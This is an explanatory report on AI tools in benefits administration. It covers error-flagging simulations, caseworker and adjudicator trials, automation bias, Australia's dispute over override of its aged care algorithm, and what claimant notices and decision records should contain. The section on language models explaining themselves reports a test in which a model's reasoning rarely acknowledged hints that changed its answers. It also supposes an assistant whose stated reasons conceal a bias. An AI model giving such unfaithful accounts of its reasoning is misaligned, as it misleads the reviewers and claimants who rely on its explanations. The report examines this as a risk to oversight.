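Twenty-seven of the jurisdictions started at or above the 6% payment error rate that triggers cost-sharing. Risk scores alone brought 25 below it, AI flags alone 19, and the combination 26. In 22 of the 25 jurisdictions where both risk scores alone and the combination worked, the combination cost less. The flags did much better in some states than in others. In California, reaching the target took reviewers about ten times as long with only risk scores as with only flags. In Massachusetts, the flags alone never reached it, because too many errors left no trace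 in the file.

Much of this advantage comes from the assumptions. In an hour, a reviewer can check 12 flags, about 10 of them real, and correct nearly eight errors. The same reviewer could instead search six parts of ordinary files and, if one part in five contains an error, correct an average of 0.6 errors. When Chohlas-Wood assumed that ordinary searches succeed 80% of the time, the typical cost of using risk scores alone fell from seven times to 2.8 times that of the combination.

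Even if the risk scores identified exactly which cases contained an error, using them alone would still cost three times as much as using the combination, because reviewers would not know where in the file to look. An agency that refers a case should therefore tell the reviewer what seems wrong with it.

Success still depends on reviewers correcting the errors behind the flags. When they corrected only 60% of the real errors, the combination succeeded in 24 jurisdictions instead of 26, since nobody searched the flagged files for other errors.

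In most cases, the extra reviews cost the state far less than even the lowest cost-sharing penalty. These savings don't include the cost of building the system and correcting the errors it finds, or account for claimants who wait longer, have to send more documents or lose a benefit they should have received. Chohlas-Wood recommends that states trying this on real cases measure waiting times, paperwork and access to the correct benefit alongside the error rate.

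## What human reviewers do with a model's advice

Chohlas-Wood's simulation assumed that reviewers would correct 80% of the real errors an AI flagged. Real reviewers also have to recognise when the AI is wrong. Two trials published in March 2026 observed what people do with a language model's advice about benefits, and only one found that people relied on it too much.

### Los Angeles: a chatbot with planted mistakes

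Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles for *LLMs in social services* (2026). These caseworkers help people apply for SNAP and other programs but do not decide who is eligible. Their mistakes can still keep people from getting benefits. Someone wrongly told they don't qualify may never apply, and then there is no decision to appeal.

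Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules, drawn from a set of 770 that the researchers had based on errors found in SNAP audits. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A client aged 60 or over could, but a younger client without a disability could not. The researchers asked everyone not to look anything up.

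A control group of 31 caseworkers saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. Language models had written the suggestions in advance, and SNAP experts helped pick the most helpful correct version and the most plausible wrong one. The researchers could then set how many of each caseworker's 45 suggestions were wrong, from none to 21.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers | Caseworkers' average score |
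|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
| 53 to 73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80 to 93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96 to 100% | 51 | 76% |

The best chatbots raised caseworkers' average score by 27 percentage points, a large gain for people with an average of four years' experience. But once the chatbot was about 80% accurate, scores rose more slowly than its accuracy. Even when every suggestion was correct, caseworkers got only 65% of the hard questions right. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and consider it a much larger problem than wrong suggestions, if chatbots keep improving.

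But wrong suggestions did a lot of harm where they appeared. For 35 of the questions, the researchers had both a correct and a wrong suggestion, so they could compare the effects. They classed each question as easy, medium or hard by how well the control group did on it.

| Suggestion | Easy (4 questions) | Medium (11) | Hard (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 54% | 22% |
| Correct | 85% | 79% | 68% |
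| Wrong | 30% | 22% | 13% |

On easy questions, a correct suggestion raised caseworkers' accuracy by about 10 points and a wrong one lowered it by 45. A chatbot would therefore have to be right on about 81% of easy questions to avoid making caseworkers less accurate overall. On hard questions it would need to be right only 17% of the time, because caseworkers' unaided accuracy was already so low that wrong suggestions could do little harm. The figure for easy questions is based on only four questions, and a real chatbot's mistakes may be less convincing than the wrong suggestions tested, which experts picked for plausibility. Still, an agency would do well to find out which questions its staff already answer correctly before giving them advice on everything.

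Caseworkers could not tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. The correlation between a chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Caseworkers reported following about 70% of suggestions, and their agreement did not differ significantly between accurate and inaccurate chatbots. Some people simply tended to agree more than others.

Caseworkers whose chatbot was at least 80% accurate would, on average, have scored higher by copying every answer. The test gave them no information that the chatbot lacked, so this result does not show that caseworkers should be removed. In a real interview, a caseworker might learn that a client's "cash gift" was a loan. The experiment shows that reviewers add little when they see the same facts as the model, have no manual and spend a median of 37 seconds per question.

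The company Nava built the chatbot that inspired the experiment. It got 85% of the multiple-choice questions right, and 76% when the researchers asked some of them without answer options. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a 14-week pilot of the chatbot with 61 caseworkers. About 65% of those with access used it, sending an average of 14 prompts each, and use declined over time.

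### Colorado: drafts that adjudicators rewrote

Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, worked with adjudicators who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. Their tool read what the worker and employer had written, suggested topics to follow up, and drafted questions to send to either side. It did not recommend a decision. The adjudicator could edit or delete each question and add others.

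Eight adjudicators worked on past claims in which the worker had quit, alternating each week between using the tool and working without it. Four of them handled each claim, two with the tool and two without, which produced 788 drafts. Members of the agency's quality team then compared drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

The tool saved an average of four seconds per draft, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The quality team showed no clear preference between drafts written with and without it. Adjudicators asked slightly more questions when they used it, an average of 4.3 instead of 3.8. All eight adjudicators still called the tool useful, and half thought it saved them time.

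An agency that tested the model only against its old files would have credited the AI with an improvement that people also achieved without it. The quality team preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questions the agency had actually sent at the time in 54% of comparisons, and preferred the agency's questions in 31%. But it also preferred what the trial's adjudicators wrote unaided to the agency's questions, by 56% to 26%. These adjudicators had no backlog, saw each claim laid out neatly on one screen and knew they were being studied. They may also have been better than average to begin with.

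The tool may have made the quality of adjudicators' drafts more even. Two adjudicators said it often helped them find new topics, and the quality team strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with it. Their drafts had been noticeably worse than their colleagues' without the tool, but were as good with it. This would matter to claimants, whose chances should not depend on which adjudicator handles their case, but a result from two people could easily disappear in a larger trial. The agency also needed a model it could run without sending claimants' data elsewhere, so it used a small one. A stronger model might have saved more time.

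### Why only one trial found over-reliance

The Colorado adjudicators kept 22% of the model's drafts unedited and threw away about 1%. The quality team preferred the edited versions to the raw ones. Magesh and colleagues report no evidence of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong.

However, their trial could not have measured it well. Nobody had planted mistakes in the drafts, so we don't know how many of the unedited ones needed editing. In Los Angeles, the researchers knew which suggestions were wrong, so they could count how often people accepted them.

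The tasks also differed. Reviewers can edit a drafted question, and a poor one usually leads only to another round of letters, but they can only accept or reject a suggested answer. The Colorado adjudicators were also doing their usual work and had the claim in front of them, while the Los Angeles caseworkers said that only about half the questions resembled their daily work. The results are compatible if people correct a model best when they know the subject and can see the evidence.

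In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania during a period when a technical fault gave staff some incorrect risk scores. Staff followed the score less often when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They knew what the caller had said, which the tool did not use.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three Dutch experiments that gave people the same advice but attributed it either to an algorithm or to a human expert. Neither the general public nor 1,345 civil servants followed the advice more when it was attributed to the algorithm. In the second experiment, 904 members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group. The civil servants did not show this pattern, possibly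 because the childcare benefits scandal had just made them alert to discrimination. These experiments suggest that officials do not trust algorithms more than human experts, but they do not show that officials would notice wrong advice from either.

### Changing what the reviewer sees

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested whether showing people a model's confidence helps them judge the quality of its advice. Online workers who had to predict people's incomes relied on the model more when its confidence was high, as they should, but their decisions did not become more accurate overall.

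Showing a model's confidence improves decisions only if caseworkers do better than the model on the claims where it is unsure. Suppose a model is 60% confident about each of 30 claims and is right about 18 of them. If a caseworker sees the low confidence, ignores the model and also gets 18 right, the decisions are no more accurate than before. Gosciak and colleagues also warn that confidence scores may help little if people and models make similar mistakes.

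Uncertainty can be expressed usefully in words as well as in numbers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with them less and answered more questions correctly, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Hedges help only if they appear on the answers most likely to be wrong, and language models often sound confident when they are wrong.

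Showing evidence with an AI's answer can lead people to trust it too much. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations, including highlighted words in product reviews, made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that people trusted answers more if they came with citations, even random ones, though trust fell among people who checked them. A link to the policy manual is therefore useful if a caseworker has time to open it, but may otherwise mislead them.

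General warnings about a model's limits have not worked well. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allows judges to consider risk scores only if the scores come with written warnings about their limits. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, tested such warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, using 50 past cases with known outcomes. The warnings changed people's estimates of risk but not their decisions about bail. Stronger graphic warnings, combined with feedback and payment for accuracy, made people follow the advice less, but mostly when it was good.

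Making people think before they see the advice looks more promising. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to choose before the AI's suggestion appeared, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. People rated the most effective designs worst, so an agency that chose its software by staff satisfaction might reject them.

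DWP goes further by hiding its advances score from reviewers altogether. An agency could instead ask reviewers for a provisional judgment before showing them what the model flagged. They would form an independent view and still learn about the second employer or the missing payslip.

All these display experiments used members of the public rather than benefits officials, and the tasks mostly had little at stake. None tested a statement that separates doubts about facts, rules and predictions, like the one for Rosa's caseworker. An agency should try such a statement on its own staff, with some planted mistakes, before relying on it.

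### What makes a review real

A better display helps little if caseworkers have no time to read it. Spending two minutes checking Claude's reading of each of their 150,000 monthly documents would take Maryland's caseworkers 5,000 hours a month, the full-time work of about 31 people. An agency that expects to save most of its processing time has probably not budgeted for this.

Reviewers also need to see the evidence itself, not only the model's account of it. With the payslips and the new-hire record on the same screen, Rosa's caseworker might notice that the two employers share an address.

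A caseworker who doubts a model's advice must have the authority to pay the claim, pause recovery or ask for more evidence without having to prove that the model is faulty. HMRC's Child Benefit staff, by contrast, were following a process that suspended payments first.

The authority to override a score means little if using it is risky for the caseworker. A caseworker who overrides a score and turns out to be wrong has to explain why, while one who follows a wrong score can blame the software. Savings targets and limits on time per case also discourage overrides. Requiring a written reason only for overrides discourages them further, because agreeing then takes one click. Agencies could ask for a short reason either way, and check a sample of agreements as carefully as they check overrides.

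### Australia's dispute over the aged care algorithm

Australia recently removed one of these conditions. Its Support at Home program pays for services that help older people stay in their homes. An assessor records a person's needs in the Integrated Assessment Tool, and algorithms then set the person's funding level and priority. The Australian National Audit Office describes the system as rules-based in *Aged care single assessment system*, so it is closer to Robodebt than to a machine learning model.

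Under the current law, assessors cannot replace the tool's result even if they think it is clinically wrong. The government removed an earlier power to override the tool, which Aged Care Insite reports was against expert advice. According to Aged Care Guide, officials admitted in the Senate that they had not consulted providers or consumer advocates first. *No more Robodebt* (Wright, 2026) reports that Kate Chaney, an independent MP who introduced a bill to regulate automated decisions, said older people were losing support while their health declined. Patricia Sparrow, who heads the advocacy group COTA Australia, called for "access to a real person with authority to review and change it".

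The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman recommended a law letting officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only noted this recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027.

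The department's defence is that money for aged care is limited and a standard method shares it out consistently. This is a serious argument. If assessors could change any result, two people with the same needs might get different support because one assessor was more generous or one family argued harder. Assessors might also raise everyone's funding until the budget ran out.

But a standard method can be consistently wrong. Aged Care Insite points out that the tool combines 11 assessment instruments, each with its own error rate. If each were right 97% of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only about 72% of people. Many of those errors would be too small to change someone's funding, but nobody has published how many are large enough to do so. The department cites 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024-25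 that informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman says the trials involved earlier versions of the tool and the legislation.

The Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically correct, so the number of people an override would help is unknown. Recording overrides would be one way to find out. If assessors overrode 5% of 200,000 results a year, having a second assessor spend an hour on each would take about 10,000 hours, or roughly six full-time staff. If many of the overrides were for people with dementia, for example, the department would know which rule to examine. Without an override, an assessor who disagrees with a result may be tempted to exaggerate the answers until the tool gives the right one, which helps the person being assessed but hides the fault.

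The Colorado trial offers slight evidence for a middle course, since the tool may have reduced differences between adjudicators without taking away their authority. Agencies could also let assessors raise support immediately but require a second opinion before lowering it, consistent with the rule that machines may grant but not refuse.

Political support for an override has grown. HelloCare (2026) reports that a bill from Anne Ruston, the opposition's aged care spokeswoman, would restore assessors' discretion and let people assessed since November 2025 seek reassessment. In late November a parliamentary committee recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) warns that an override would not fix the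 scoring itself.

### Can human oversight make matters worse?

Ben Green (2022) takes that worry much further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argues that they rest on the untested assumption that people can do this well. Research suggests that people often can't spot a model's mistakes or tell when to override it. A policy that relies on them to do so gives the public a false sense of security. It also lets an agency adopt a faulty tool on the promise that someone will catch its errors, and lets the agency and its vendor blame that person for any errors that get through.

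HMRC's and DWP's assurances that staff made the adverse decisions are open to this criticism, because they do not cover how well those staff corrected the data or the model.

A defender of human review can answer that poor oversight is better than none. Michigan's fraud findings were wrong about half as often when staff took part. If staff involvement explains even part of that difference, removing them would have harmed thousands of people. The Pennsylvania hotline also suggests that reviewers can catch errors when they have information the model lacks.

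Some people value a human decision for reasons other than accuracy. A claimant who is about to lose an income may reasonably want someone to listen and be answerable for the result. But a reviewer who spends 37 seconds on a file and almost always agrees with the model does not provide that.

Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review that case, and the agency would need approval before proceeding. This would slow down useful tools as well as harmful ones, and a small agency may struggle to run a proper trial. But the Colorado trial needed only eight adjudicators and six reviewers, and it kept the agency from assuming that the tool saved time just because staff were enthusiastic about it.

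Australia could apply the same standard to Support at Home. Two assessors could independently assess a random sample of older people without seeing the algorithm's result, while other assessors could see the result and be allowed to change it. Comparing their decisions would show how often the algorithm departs from expert judgment, how often experts disagree with each other, and whether overrides bring people closer to the support they need. The government has commissioned an independent review of the algorithms, due in the first half of 2027, which could include such a test.

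## The notice to the claimant and the record behind it

Reviewers and auditors will miss some wrong decisions, and the claimant is often best placed to notice them. Rosa, for example, knows whether she has a second job, but she can correct the agency only if it tells her it suspects she has one.

In July 2011, Idaho's Department of Health and Welfare cut the support budgets of adults with developmental disabilities. The money came from Medicaid, the US health program for people with low incomes or disabilities, and paid for care that let them live at home. Some budgets fell by as much as 42%, according to a complaint quoted by Courthouse News. The department's notice listed factors that might have affected a budget, but Judge Lynn Winmill wrote that it "does not explain which combination of factors actually affected each participant's budget", as quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid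 cuts* (2014).

### What two hidden formulas contained

Idaho called its budget formula a "trade secret" until the claimants' lawsuit forced it to reveal the method, according to the ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties group. The formula was simple. An assessor visited the person and filled in a form of about six pages. Software then started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer, so anyone with a list of those amounts can check the calculation line by line. For one woman, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, before further adjustments.

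Disclosure also exposed faults that no explanation of a single budget could have revealed. In *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), Winmill described how the department had built the formula. The department started with 3,512 past records and threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Many more had missing or unbelievable data, including a budget of $24 million, and the software could use only 733. Staff estimated that the formula would give 10 to 15% of people too little, which is 360 to 540 of the roughly 3,600 in the program, but the department never checked.

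Before the state abolished manual reconsideration, staff had raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. People who sought reconsideration probably had stronger cases than most, so 62% is not the formula's overall error rate. Winmill still ruled that the formula was unreliable enough to violate due process. An earlier order against the cuts had restored about $30 million a year in support, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*.

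Winmill also rejected three drafts of a new notice. The third had a single box for changes that the assessor had "observed or verified". A man whose budget fell because he could supposedly now dress himself would not have known whether the assessor had watched him do it or heard about it from someone else. Winmill suggested separate boxes and a space to explain how the assessor had verified the change, so the man would have known whose account to dispute.

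Arkansas made a similar change in 2016, when it replaced nurses' judgment with a formula for setting hours of home care. The formula sorted people into "resource utilization groups", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. About 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the program faced cuts, typically of 20 to 50%, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by a lawyer who represented some of them. In 2018 a court barred the state from using the formula until the state had properly adopted it. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the court ruled against the state because it had not told the public how significant the change was, so the court did not have to decide whether the formula was accurate.

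Knowing what the formula counted still helped claimants. *ARChoices*, a guide by the charity Legal Aid of Arkansas, lists the diagnoses, treatments and tasks that mattered in an assessment. It explains that "eating" meant getting food into the mouth, not preparing a meal. Without that definition, someone who could hold a fork but not cook would have had no way to know how to answer.

### A notice for Rosa

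To object, a claimant needs to know which facts the agency relied on, where they came from, which rule it applied, and how it calculated the result. The notice should also explain what is uncertain, what evidence would change the result, how long the claimant has to appeal, and whether payment continues in the meantime.

Suppose Connecticut awards Rosa $81 a month in SNAP, based on her average pay over twelve weeks. The new-hire match then brings her file back to a caseworker, who decides that the last four weeks are a better guide and cuts the benefit to $24. (The benefit formula here is simplified and leaves out housing costs.) Her notice, dated October 5, might read:

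> We are cutting your SNAP benefit from $81 to $24 a month, starting November 1. We now count your pay from the café as $1,397.50 a month. In the last four weeks you earned $420, $390, $180 and $310, an average of $325 a week, which we multiplied by 4.3. You told us the $180 by phone, and the other three amounts come from your payslips. We are not sure that these four weeks are typical. Our policy is to use the last 30 days of pay unless they do not show what you can expect to earn. Over the last twelve weeks, you averaged $270 a week. If we used that figure, you would keep $81 a month. To show that your pay will be lower, send us your work schedule or a note from your manager. A national list of new hires shows that you have a job at Harbor Street Foods. We do not know whether this is a second job or another name for the café, and we have not counted any pay from it. Please tell us which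 it is. You can appeal until January 3. If you appeal by October 15, we will keep paying you $81 a month until there is a decision. If you lose, you may have to repay $57 for each of those months. To appeal or see your file, call 555-0100.

The second page would show the calculation both ways:

| | Last four weeks | Last twelve weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pay | $1,397.50 | $1,161.00 |
| After a 20% deduction for earnings | $1,118.00 | $928.80 |
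| After a standard deduction of $200 | $918.00 | $728.80 |
| 30% of the remainder, rounded up | $276 | $219 |
| Benefit ($300 maximum minus the line above) | $24 | $81 |

Rosa can act on each doubt in this notice. The possible second job has not cost her anything, because the agency has not treated an unexplained match as income. If it had counted that income and left her to disprove it, it would have been repeating Robodebt's method, even with a plainly worded notice. A caseworker could also phone the café before sending anything.

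An agency that promises to continue benefits during an appeal should test whether a claimant's request actually stops the cut. One Arkansas claimant, Jacquelyn Dearmore, appealed a cut in her home care from 33 hours a week to 24 and ticked a box asking to keep her hours in the meantime. The state cut them two weeks later anyway, according to a lawsuit reported by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Her lawyer said she had to skip about one meal a day.

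### Should the notice include a percentage?

The agency could have told Rosa that it was "80% confident" in its decision. That figure might mean only that a policy tool gave the same answer eight times out of ten, but Rosa might think that 80% of her income was verified, or that she had a 20% chance of winning an appeal.

People misread even familiar probabilities. In a survey published in 2005, Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow meant. New York was the only city where most people chose the forecasters' meaning, that it rains on 30% of days like tomorrow. Many people in the European cities thought it would rain over 30% of the area or for 30% of the time. Claimants are likely to be less familiar with benefits notices than with daily weather forecasts, because they may see only one notice a year.

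A high confidence figure could also discourage people with good evidence. If Rosa has a letter from her manager, the agency's confidence before it read that letter is a poor guide to her chances.

The case for numbers is that words can be too vague. "We are not sure" could describe a 5% doubt or a 50% one, and an agency could put it in every notice until people ignored it. Rosa's notice partly avoids this by giving the two possible amounts, $24 and $81, which are precise and which readers can understand without knowing about probability. The percentage can go in the decision record, where an adviser can find it and ask how the agency measured it. Agencies should test both versions by asking claimants what they would do next after reading each one.

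### The record behind the notice

The notice has to be short, so the agency needs a fuller record of how it reached the decision. Rosa's might contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data and sources | Payslips for $420, $390 and $310, received October 1. Phone note, September 28: Rosa earned $180 in the other week, and her manager expects shorter winter hours. New-hire record, copied September 25. Earlier payslips, from her application. |
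| Rule | SNAP income policy, in the version in force on October 1 |
| Calculation | Both columns of the table above |
| Models | Risk model 4.2; policy assistant 2.1 |
| Prompt | "Which pay period should I use for a café worker with uneven weekly pay?" |
| Output | "Use the last 30 days." |
| Confidence | Risk score of 30%. Eight of ten repeated answers chose 30 days. |
| Referral reason | Unexplained new-hire match; missing payslip |
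| Reviewer's changes and reasons | Counted nothing from the second employer: "not confirmed". Changed the period from twelve weeks to four: "recent pay is the best guide". |
| Notice sent | Full text, sent by post on October 5 |

An adviser reading this would soon see that the caseworker had left the shorter winter hours out of the question, even though Rosa had told the agency about them. The policy assistant therefore answered without the most important fact. A record containing only the answer would not have shown this omission.

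The agency has to save the data as they stood on the day of the decision, because a later update could overwrite the new-hire record. It also has to save the language model's exact output, since the same prompt may produce a different answer next time. Stewart proposes that claimants should be able to test the version of the model that made the decision. If the agency has not kept that version, Stewart proposes a presumption in the claimant's favour, which gives the agency a reason to keep it.

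### Which kinds of reason help?

Software can generate reasons in several forms. A feature list names the facts that most influenced a result. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts that would have led to a different result. A rule-based reason gives the rule and the facts the agency applied it to.

| Form | Example for Rosa | What she can check |
|---|---|---|
| Feature list | "Main factors: income, employer match" | Very little, because it gives no values |
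| Counterfactual | "You would have kept $81 if you had earned $270 a week" | Whether she did earn $270, if she knows which weeks count |
| Rule-based reason | "We use the last 30 days unless they are not typical. You averaged $325 a week." | The payslips, the arithmetic and whether those weeks were typical |

Idaho's original notice was in effect a feature list. Rule-based reasons are the most useful of the three for an eligibility decision, but they cannot explain a risk score, because it does not come from a rule that anyone wrote.

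Researchers have often recommended counterfactuals for that purpose. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that this confuses contesting a decision with what they call recourse, which means changing your circumstances to meet the conditions next time. A counterfactual suits recourse, as when a rejected borrower can pay off a debt and apply again. In Rosa's case it amounts to advice to work fewer hours, but if the decision was wrong, she should not have to change anything.

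Freiesleben and colleagues also prove that counterfactuals and two other common explanation methods cannot, by themselves, show that a particular decision was wrong. Suppose a risk model flags Rosa, who earns $325 a week, but would not flag an otherwise identical person earning $324. If the two should be treated alike, the model is wrong about one of them, but not necessarily about Rosa.

They identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision:

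- A fact the agency used is wrong, and correcting it changes the result. This would apply if the agency had counted pay from Harbor Street Foods and Rosa proved that it was the café.
- The agency left out a fact that changes the result, such as the manager's plan to cut her hours.
- Equally good models disagree about the person. If seven of ten such models would flag Rosa and three would not, at least three of the ten are wrong about her, whichever answer is correct. A model chosen at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong.

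The third kind seems weaker than the others because it does not show which models are wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. Disagreement among models is a good reason to review Rosa's case. So is the phone note about her winter hours, which shows that the caseworker overlooked something but not how far her pay will fall. A signed work schedule could be enough to restore the $81, but an agency that requires one before reopening the file is asking for too much evidence at that stage.

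Huang and Grote find counterfactuals particularly poor at exposing mistakes in the data. Their example is a mortgage applicant whose bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. Many counterfactuals about her application may be true, but only one that mentions that ratio will alert her to the error. It is easier to show her the record and ask whether it is right.

They still see a use for counterfactuals if people can choose their own and try several, with help from a caseworker. Otherwise the agency can pick the ones that suit it. It could not provide them all, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. Three features can be changed in seven combinations, and ten in 1,023. For a benefit calculated by fixed rules, a simpler version would be an online calculator filled in with Rosa's figures, which she could change.

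### Checking notices against the rules

Software can also check a notice before the agency sends it. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) describes a system built for CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. A language model, OpenAI's o1, translates each eligibility rule into a logical formula and keeps its legal citation. It then does the same for the reason in the notice. A program called a solver tests whether the rules, the reason, the facts and the outcome can all be true together. If they conflict, it lists the rules involved.

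Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla tested the system on 50 cases reconstructed from published hearing decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. They ran each case once with its real outcome and once with the outcome reversed, so that the reason no longer supported it. The system classified about 98% of these correctly, and all its errors were in the student cases. It was worse at identifying the rule behind a conflict. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.83 for citizenship and 0.51 for income.

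Reversing the outcome creates an obvious contradiction, such as approving someone because their income is too high, but real notices usually fail in subtler ways. In one of the test cases, San Diego County ended a man's benefits because "gross income exceeds the gross income limit for a household of one". The system passed this notice, although the reason included neither his income nor the limit.

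The missing figures are in the hearing decision. The county had counted $728.11 a month from a job and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, a total of $2,678.41. The limit was $1,354, or $2,082 under a more generous test. The man did not dispute these amounts. But suppose he had received $450 in unemployment benefits every two weeks and the county had recorded $900. His true income would have been $1,703.26, below the higher limit. With the wrong figure in his file, the system would still have passed the notice. An agency could use such a tool to catch reasons that don't fit the law, but the claimant still has to see the figures.

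The same decision quotes a California rule that a county must not count any part of a household's future income that is uncertain, so a county that admits it is unsure about some income has given a reason to leave it out. For example, if a recipient's pay varies but she expects at least $200 a month, the county counts only $200.

### When a language model explains itself

A language model can write a fluent reason for its answer, but that reason may not be what produced the answer. It writes the explanation token by token, like any other text, without looking up a log of its earlier calculations. If it has already answered "use the last 30 days", it will probably go on to justify 30 days.

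In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this by putting hints about the answer in test questions. When a hint changed the answer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the company's models, gave, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but an agency should test its own before assuming so.

This matters less when the rule leaves no room for judgment. If Rosa's income is over a fixed limit, the refusal is correct whatever led the model to it, and anyone can check the figures. But the choice between four weeks and twelve is a judgment. Suppose the policy assistant is more likely to recommend four weeks when the claimant has a foreign name. Its explanation would probably still cite the income policy, and a caseworker who pasted it into the notice would give Rosa a reason that played no part in the recommendation.

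The agency can check whether a claimant's name affects the model's output by running the same prompt several times with only the name changed. It should also store the model's explanation as model output and require the caseworker to write the reason for the decision separately.

### Do claimants with evidence win more often?

Stewart compared the value of explanations with that of evidence in 168 disputes about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Thirty of these concern government benefits or other public services, including Robodebt, MiDAS, Idaho and Arkansas. Stewart found the 168 disputes in legal databases, regulators' records, journalism and academic surveys. For each one, Stewart recorded whether the people affected had obtained evidence about how the system worked, how well the organisation had explained its decision, and who won. A settlement of at least $50,000 counted as a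 win.

| Access to evidence | Resolved cases | Won |
|---|---|---|
| Full or partial | 109 | 101 (93%) |
| None | 11 | 1 (9%) |

The quality of the explanation made almost no difference to the outcome. People with evidence won 92 to 94% of the time whether the explanation was detailed, partial or missing. All four people who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

These figures do not show that giving claimants evidence would raise their success rate to 93%. Lawyers tend to turn down cases they cannot prove, and organisations often settle when the evidence looks bad for them. Stewart acknowledges both problems and does not claim that access caused the wins. In borderline cases, Stewart counted people who could make a specific, testable claim about the system as having partial access, and those who could only call it biased as having none. This strengthens the link between access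 and winning, because people with specific claims would probably win more often anyway.

Stewart also classified every case alone, and the paper's tables disagree slightly about how many were resolved. The study probably leaves out most ordinary benefits appeals, because they rarely reach a legal database. It is evidence that people seldom win in court without seeing how a system worked, but weaker evidence that a better notice would have helped them.

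### Privacy, trade secrets and gaming

Opening the record can expose other people, such as a neighbour who reported Rosa or a colleague whose wages are listed. The agency can remove those details and still show her the facts it used about her. Letting people query a model is riskier, because enough answers could reveal sensitive information or allow someone to copy the model. Huang and Grote therefore accept a limit on the number of queries, although this makes it harder for claimants to find what they need. Keeping full records is also a privacy risk, so an agency should limit access to them and delete them once the time for challenges has passed.

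Trade secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold a document when officials use it to decide someone's benefits. Idaho's assessors scored people with a copyrighted booklet of about 20 pages, then copied the scores onto worksheets by hand. A difference of a few points could change a person's budget by thousands of dollars. The department let claimants look at the booklet but not copy it or use it at a hearing. The booklet's publisher feared that it would lose sales and that people would learn which answers to give. Judge Winmill decided that the risk of uncorrected errors outweighed these concerns, and suggested disclosing only the scoring pages and worksheets, under a court order to keep them confidential.

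Idaho later tried to keep the manual for a different assessment secret, but the court did not allow it in a September 2023 ruling, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Medicaid Program* (2023). At the time, 20 other states and the District of Columbia used that assessment. Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023) reported that the court said the state could instead choose a tool whose owner does not withhold such information. An agency can avoid this kind of dispute by requiring disclosure in the purchase contract.

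The publisher also worries that people will learn to give the right answers, which is a risk with any published rule. Some people will exaggerate, but an assessor can check a diagnosis or watch someone eat. The Arkansas guide also helped honest claimants mention needs they might have left out.

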